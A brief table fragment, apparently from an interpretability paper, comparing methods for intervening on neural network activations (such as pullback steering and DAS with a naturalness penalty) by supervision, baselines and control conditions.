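| Onion intervention | Intended sequences | Yes | No shrinking scale, networks that cannot peel | Untrained networks |
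| Spline through averages | Activations and correct answers | No | Straight paths | Shuffled answers, earlier layers |
| Pullback steering | Target outputs | Yes | Straight paths, another route between outputs | Earlier layers |
| Diffusion model of activations | Activations from web text | No | Correction of unedited activations | Correction of a random vector, restoring only the length |
| DAS with a naturalness penalty | Predicted outputs, averages of natural activations | Yes, except in one version | New classes | Wrong algorithms, nonlinear maps |
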